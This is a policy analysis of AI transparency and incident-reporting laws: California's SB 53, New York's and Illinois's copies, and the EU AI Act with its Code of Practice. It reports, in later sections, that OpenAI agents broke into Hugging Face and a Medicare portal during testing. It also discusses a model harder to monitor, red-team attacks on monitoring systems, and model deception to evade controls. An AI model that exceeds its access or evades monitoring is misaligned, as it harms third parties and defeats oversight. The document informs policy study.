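When Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 without its model card, it faced questions from British lawmakers but no penalty. The same delay would now break California law if the model were above a certain size. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, and the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. California mostly requires companies to publish information, while the EU requires them to give most of the detail to regulators and to businesses that build on their models.

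### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started training one that will need that many (AGORA's unofficial copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

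| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of its risk assessments to that report | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no such statements about whether it follows its framework | No | Yes |
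| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Deploying means making the model available to an outside party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, though the company may have to send state officials summaries of the risks from using it internally.

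The basic report would fit on one page. It gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card with several of these facts, but also with test results for different groups of people, which SB 53 does not require.

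A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. The Act sets no minimum level of detail for these summaries. A developer doesn't have to state how many attempts the model had at each task, how human experts scored, or which results would have changed its conclusion, all of which are part of the STREAM standard. A developer can include the summaries in its system card, so one that already publishes a long card may have little to add.

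The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk has to be a foreseeable one that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
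- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Most of the harm that chatbots may do to individuals falls outside this definition. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. Even if all those claims were true, OpenAI would not have to discuss such harms in a transparency report. The required report will contain little that helps hospitals or patients make their own decisions.

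Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

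The company also has to follow its own framework. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework risked mainly its reputation, but now California's attorney general can sue it. This makes a specific framework more useful to outsiders but riskier for the company, because a broken promise is much easier to identify when the framework names a test, a score and a safeguard than when it promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". A careful lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less. The Act requires the framework to address ten topics, but a company can still cover each one vaguely.

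**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the Act, and only against a large frontier developer. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report breaks the Act but faces no civil penalty under it. A company accused of making a false statement has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

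SB 53 does not require developers to disclose the size of a model's training dataset or the computing power and energy used for the model. The Stanford index found the least disclosure on these subjects. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to post a high-level summary of their training data.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk and its rules on what a transparency report must contain. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, although the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of its other provisions a marked departure.

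The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's SB 53 mainly by creating an office in New York's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The office can consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, require companies to send it their safety frameworks. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's main definitions every year, but it can't change them itself. New York can therefore respond faster if the published summaries turn out to be too thin. The RAISE Act also requires a framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 lacks.

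A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the company renews it every two years or when something material changes. It contains nothing about the model's risks, so the requirement is only a little like a licence. Large developers also share the cost of running the office. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. For breaches of the main duties, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

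Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws. It has the same maximum penalties as New York's and a similar disclosure statement, which companies renew every year. Its best-known addition is a yearly independent audit. In a smaller addition, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. Researchers on a project such as Evaluation Cards could then collect the summaries automatically instead of searching through long PDFs, provided that companies put figures in them.

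In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so it appears to apply from 2027, even though part of the report summarises assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. This mismatch should make little difference to a large developer that also operates in California, which already requires a framework.

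The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together have created a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide. A company can write one version of most documents for all three states.

### The EU's documents and their readers

The AI Act applies to more developers than the state laws do. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose AI models, whatever their revenue. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model can therefore be subject to the EU's heaviest duties and exempt from SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope can seem small but have often blocked legislation.

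Under Article 53, a developer must do four things:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give businesses that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

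Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

The Act leaves much of the practical detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

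The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which resembles the UK government's table of recipients more closely than any other legal document does. The form marks whether each item should go to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these models), national authorities, or downstream providers (businesses that build the model into their own products).

| Information | Intended recipients |
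|---|---|
| Release date, ways of getting the model, licence, acceptable uses | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Kinds and maximum size of inputs and outputs | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Types and origins of the training data | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| How the company designed and trained the model, and why | AI Office, national authorities |
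| How it selected its data and looked for unsuitable or biased material | AI Office, national authorities |
| Computing power, training time and energy use | AI Office, national authorities |

Downstream providers also need instructions for building the model into a product. They should receive their part of the form without having to ask. If they need more information to understand the model or comply with the law, the developer normally has 14 days to answer. The authorities get their part only if the AI Office requests it, either for its own work or for a national authority. A developer must therefore have the whole form ready at release, but the AI Office may never see it. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form.

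The law gives downstream users far more information than the UK scheme of 2023 did, but only if they build AI products. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic assistant is not a downstream provider, so it has to rely on the assistant's maker to pass on the important information.

The Code also requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to send the AI Office a Model Report. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how much safety margin remains, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe its tests and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more.

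These requirements cover sample questions and what would change the company's conclusion, two gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the public reports of 2025. Random samples let an official check whether the model failed a task or only gave its answer in the wrong format. The AI Office also receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may get a summary with sensitive material removed, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

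The Model Report is roughly equivalent to a medicine dossier, except that an AI developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release its model. The developer only has to give the AI Office the report by the day of release. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and has provided an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Millions of people may therefore be using the model before an official finds a weak argument in the report.

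Every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training data by the time it releases the model in the EU, using the Commission's template. The developer describes the public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data it used. For scraped material, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them, though smaller companies can list fewer.

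A newspaper could use the list to check whether a developer scraped its site heavily, but other parts of the template are much less precise. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the 1.2 trillion tokens that AI21 Labs reported in 2024 would fall in the same band as a dataset a thousandth of that size. The summary should therefore raise scores on some of the Stanford index's questions about data sources, but it won't bring back figures like those AI21 Labs stopped publishing.

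### One model in California and the EU

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the whole EU Code, and it releases Heron to the public in California and the EU on the same day.

| Place | Item | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework | Public | Already online; material changes within 30 days |
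| California | Transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments | Public | By release |
| California | Summary of training data (AB 2013) | Public | Before release |
| California | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| EU | Notice that Heron crosses the systemic-risk threshold | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that Heron will meet it |
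| EU | Safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
| EU | Model Report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU | Documentation for building products with Heron | Downstream providers | At release; further information normally within 14 days of a request |
| EU | Full technical documentation | AI Office, and national authorities through it | Ready at release; sent by the date in any request |
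| EU | Summary of training data | Public | By release |
| EU | Summaries of the framework and Model Report | Public | Only where necessary for systemic risk; no fixed date |

On release day, California's officials receive nothing about Heron that the public can't read. The confidential filings to the state cover internal use and incidents, and the company keeps the evidence behind its transparency report, so an official who doubts Heron's biology results has to start from the published summary. In the EU, the AI Office has the full argument, the samples and the right to ask for more, but the public may have only a short summary.

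The company will probably publish one system card for the whole world, so Europeans can read what California requires it to disclose. Californian officials don't benefit in the same way from the Model Report, because the AI Office has to keep it confidential.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer, 3% would be $60 million, 60 times the maximum California could seek for a single violation of SB 53. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

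The Commission made information requests in August 2026. In a formal request under the Act, the Commission specifies what it wants, why, and by when, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A request lets officials read documentation that the developer has kept on file and use it as evidence, but it doesn't mean that the Commission has found a breach.

The first prominent allegation under California's SB 53 came from a watchdog group outside government, the Midas Project, which in February 2026 accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that at that level the company's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording ambiguous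 and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both High cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't believe this model had that ability.

The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could clarify afterwards. SB 53 enabled the watchdog to compare a published framework with a published system card without inside information. But the watchdog couldn't examine OpenAI's evidence about how long the model could work alone, and it had no right to sue under the Act.

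California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter, the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. The suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53.

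OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The choice of laws suggests that SB 53 is limited in its remedies and in its coverage of testing. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, though a court may count many violations. He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. The attack also happened during testing, when a developer has no duty to publish a transparency report. SB 53 could still cover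 such conduct if a company broke the part of its framework on internal use, but the attorney general would have to show exactly which commitment it broke.

### "Trust but verify" and its critics

SB 53 exists partly because a stronger bill, SB 1047, failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and based their recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". SB 53 followed three months after the report.

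The principle is a response to the evidence dilemma. Specific tests written into a statute might be obsolete within a year, so the state leaves the methods to the companies and uses what they disclose to write better rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence.

A year later, a longer Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defended the approach but accepted that California should pass further laws on the subject after SB 53. By then, the risks were no longer hypothetical, since models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The Carnegie team thinks the law's success depends on how California carries it out, including how much detail it expects in safety frameworks. The team also wants the state to improve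 its ability to evaluate models and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

Several contributors have moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 working group, is now at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings under SB 53. They worked on the report before these moves, and their experience is useful, but few of the people closest to this policy are neutral about it.

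Critics of SB 53 object that the state has too little power to verify what companies report, and the text of the Act supports them. It gives no state office the right to inspect a developer's test records or run its own tests, and it doesn't require an outside audit. A company that redacts something must keep the original for five years, but the Act doesn't specify who may see it. The main checks are protections for employees who report violations, the ban on misleading statements, and the threat of a lawsuit, all of which work best once someone suspects a problem.

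The attorney general can still investigate under his general powers, but the OpenAI case shows how slow this can be. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites his office and another news outlet, he opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. His complaint alleges that the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative and says it has engaged constructively with his office. Even on OpenAI's account, the state was still trying to establish basic facts about an attack four months after it happened, although the case had drawn far more public attention than an ordinary system card receives.

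Supporters see the law's narrowness as a strength. An analysis for the California Legislature described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The Act leaves out companies behind the frontier to avoid burdening them, and it accepts documents that leading developers already publish. That keeps the cost low and makes it harder for companies to argue that the law will drive them out of the state. New York and Illinois adopted much of the same text within a year, which suggests that a modest law can spread where a more ambitious one would have stalled. If companies had to prove the safety of every model to an agency without enough experts, the agency might approve models without understanding them.

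This is a good defence of covering few companies and letting them choose their own tests, but a weaker one of giving the state so little access to the results. A law could cover the same few developers, leave their methods alone, and still let a qualified official read the full record of a biology test before relying on a summary. The EU's rules come closer to this without requiring the AI Office to approve a model in advance. California could narrow the gap by giving an existing office the right to see unredacted assessments, but it would then need staff who could tell a strong assessment from a weak one.

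## Information about models before release

A developer can wait until release day to provide California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report, and by then it may have been using the model for months. During that time, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm through the systems it can access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when no transparency report was due. If a company decides never to release a model, a duty tied to release never applies.

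Developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones, so a fault in one model can spread to later ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, put exploitable flaws into code, or corrupt its successor's training data. Outsiders who test the successor at release might not know to look for a problem that began in an earlier model.

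### Notice before and during training

The UK government's 2023 scheme included reports before and during training. Some months earlier, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, described how a government office might handle such reports. Three leading AI companies had just promised the UK early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access alone would give officials enough warning. They proposed that developers also send a "training run report" and add to it at each stage from before training until after deployment. Ideally, officials would receive one version at least a month before training and another at least a month before deployment.

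Part of the report would cover computing power: the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, and their location and supplier. Officials could use this to forecast how quickly models would improve. The rest would cover the model's intended uses and every test of its capabilities, including tests for dangerous ones. Officials couldn't learn all this by trying the finished model, partly because they lacked the expertise to run some of the tests themselves.

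The scheme would be voluntary. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and security officials. Mulani and Whittlestone recognised that a company might run fewer tests if the results could be used against it, so they suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, and possibly protection from liability. That protection seems risky, because a company that can't be sued over a danger it has reported has less reason to fix it.

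In 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to share details they couldn't publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments didn't specify those details. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggested eight kinds of information that companies could share before a training run.

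| Information | How it could help | Reason to limit what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Evaluators can reserve time, and public services can prepare | Rivals could adjust their own release plans |
| Expected computing power | Officials can see whether the model will cross a legal threshold | Rivals could estimate costs and performance |
| Training data, including any biological sequences | Officials can judge whether dangerous biological skills are likely | The data may be commercially valuable, or expose the company to copyright claims |
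| Expected capabilities and risk level | Governments can prepare, and later check the forecast | Rivals could learn about performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Officials can check that the company would notice surprises | Details could expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Officials know who is responsible and what needs protection | The site could become a target |
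| Security measures | Governments can help where protection is weak | Attackers could learn where to look |
| Who will test the model, with what time and resources | Outsiders can compare the plan with what happens | Little, since companies usually publish this later |

Officials can also check these facts against each other. For example, a company that plans to train for 90 days on a cluster that sustains 10²⁰ operations a second would use about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company has told the government to expect 10²⁶, officials can ask it to explain the difference before training begins. Belfield suggests similar comparisons between computing power, the amount of data and the capabilities the company expects.

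He doesn't think the reports would be much of a burden, because a company has to work out nearly all of this before it starts such an expensive project. On security, he suggests that a company tell the public only whether its protection meets its commitments, and give the government the details. On commercial secrets, he concludes that the benefits of publishing dates, computing power and data must be weighed against the drawbacks, but he doesn't say which are greater.

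Sharing dates and computing power in a confidential notice would provide most of the benefit of publishing them. Evaluators need to know when a model will be ready, and security agencies need to know which site to protect. Schools and job centres, which Belfield also wants to warn, could use a less precise public forecast.

### The US reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly required some of this information by law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop certain powerful models. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly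 on biological sequences.

Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the finished model and how they secured it, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and covered activities planned for the next six months. The bureau explained, in a passage Belfield quotes, that the government could not rely on a model without knowing whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate it.

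The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do so without Congress because the duty had never been put into a statute. The reports were confidential, so there is little public evidence of what officials learned from them. California's SB 53 later adopted the order's main threshold but doesn't require companies to give notice of training runs.

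### The EU's two-week notice

The EU requires early notice, but of a much narrower kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power well in advance, so they will often know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The final guidelines state explicitly that notification may be due before training is complete, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick.

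Heron, the invented model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations, would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after a twentieth of its training. The two weeks could start earlier, once the company knew how much computing power it would use.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to include the expected capabilities, the test plan or the security measures, so the Commission learns little about what the model might do. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

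A developer's duties to the Commission are less clear when it uses a model only internally. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts other purely internal uses. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and then excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

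If a company uses an unreleased model to write the code for its successor, the company could rely on the exclusion for research and the Commission on the sentence about systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission had said it would clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines.

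### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give to the Office in writing. The Office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for the filings.

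New York's RAISE Act will also require summaries every three months, but a developer there needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

A developer in California can't avoid the duty by never assessing the risk, because it must write and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages risk from internal use. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. But the developer chooses the method, and the Act doesn't specify what the summary must contain. The Act also doesn't define internal use, so a company could argue that the term excludes safety tests, such as the one in which the Hugging Face attack began.

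According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed assessments of internal use from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made these summaries confidential. Only officials who need the information may read the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

The Act is also vague about what officials should do with the summaries of internal use. It requires the Office to review companies' reports of critical safety incidents and publish anonymised information about them every year, but it has no such requirement for the summaries. It also expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' complaints with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention the summaries. An official who reads an alarming summary may therefore be unsure whom to tell.

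### What a report on internal use could contain

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three colleagues at MATS Research proposed questions that reports on internal deployments could answer. The questions cover any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important computer systems. Earlier researchers had usually considered only models the public couldn't use. Charnock's team argues that a model needs the same oversight inside the company whether or not customers can also use it.

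| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are stronger; scores on a few tests relevant to AI research; their share of the company's internal computing for running models |
| Use | The tasks they do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
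| Safety measures | The protections in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for employees; which behaviour the company looks for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

If a company can't report everything, Charnock's team suggests starting with four items: the behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from public ones, its safety measures, and the human review of changes to training. The review figure is particularly informative because a mistake that nobody catches could end up in the next model. It is also the only item for which the team cites no precedent in existing disclosures or legal duties, and the team accepts that it may have to stay in private reports to regulators.

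The public would get a general report, redacted where necessary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get more detail. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. It would write a full report after a large jump in capability, but after a quarter with little change it might only need to confirm that its earlier safety argument still held. Charnock's team prefers a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because much internal work is unrelated to the model the company is releasing.

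A report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's research plans to rivals. Under one proposal, the company would first tell regulators how the model relates to its other models, then publish this after a short delay. It could publish computing power figures in summarised form, or give them only to regulators and evaluators if publishing them might push competitors to speed up their own research. Describing how the company trains its models to behave well gives attackers little help, but details of its monitoring systems could show them how to avoid detection, so the company would publish only a general account of its monitoring.

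Confidentiality doesn't remove every reason for a company to withhold information. A company that expects regulators to object to its reports may avoid examining its own practices too closely. Mulani and Whittlestone had the same concern about pre-release reports. Charnock's team answers that companies are better off finding weaknesses early, though this assumes they intend to fix them.

The team didn't estimate how much staff time or money reporting would take. It expects most of both to go into setting up the process, after which companies could reuse their system cards, test results and confidential filings in California. This is plausible for the largest developers, but a California filing with little detail would give them little to reuse.

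### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra addresses several of the questions about safety measures by describing internal controls and a replay of coding tasks from staff. The finding that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor matters because OpenAI relies on monitoring to control the model internally.

But OpenAI published all this on release day, after employees had been using the model. The information could help outsiders judge later internal use, but it came too late for them to question the decision to let employees start using the model. A report every 90 days could have reached outsiders sooner.

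Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 compared the new model with one that was already public. Charnock's team wants a similar comparison while the stronger model is still inside the company. Anthropic came closer to this in the spring, when it published test results for its unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and disclosed a large improvement in the model's hacking ability. It also reported that, after a 24-hour period of alignment testing, employees used the model widely during the later stages of its development, and that it made them about four times as productive on average.

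Anthropic's regular risk reports suit information about unreleased models better than a system card does. Under the company's safety framework, these reports cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. But they can be six months apart, twice the 90 days that Charnock's team proposes.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these statements, and a false one might never come to light while nobody outside the company can see the models or the logs. Charnock's team is therefore too optimistic in thinking that companies have little incentive to mislead because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use later. Direct access can reveal much more. In March 2026 David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and finding several new weaknesses.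 Two months later METR published the first assessment of risk from internal use across several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

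## Reporting incidents once a model is in use

A system card partly predicts how a model will behave, while an incident report records what the model did. During testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. State officials said California's incident rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The rules probably did not cover the Medicare breach either, and it is unclear whether the EU's rules covered either one.

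### What companies have to report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
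- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could therefore copy a hospital's patient records without causing a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer. The Act's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which in FindLaw's copy also includes theft of a model's weights that leads to property damage.

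The EU Code of Practice has its own deadlines, which The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* summarises.

| Step | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The clock starts | When the developer discovers a critical safety incident | When the developer becomes aware of a serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Includes five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
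| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services for the 15-day report; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour notice | AI Office and national authorities |
| What the public sees | No individual reports; combined, anonymised information once a year from 2027 | No individual reports |

According to the copy of the law published by Counsel Stack, a legal research website, California's short form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. These rules don't require the developer to notify the organisation its model harmed. That organisation can file its own report because the form is open to the public, but the Office only has to review reports from developers.

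The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must weigh any risk to trade secrets or security before sharing them with other parts of government. The Office must send a yearly summary to the Legislature and the governor, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Act doesn't separately require publication, although the state's listing has a space for a link to the report. So few companies build frontier models that even an anonymised account might identify one of them, which gives the Office a reason to include little detail.

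The European Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies. It says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the early signs of an incident are easily lost or overwritten.

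The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies generally have 15 days to report an incident, but 10 if it may have caused a death and two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A company can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and add the rest later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

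OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. The attack took place over the weekend of 11 July, according to Tom's Hardware. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

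The software developer Simon Willison compiled the next steps in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected it. On 19 July OpenAI found an attack on one of its own internal systems and began cancelling the passwords and keys involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

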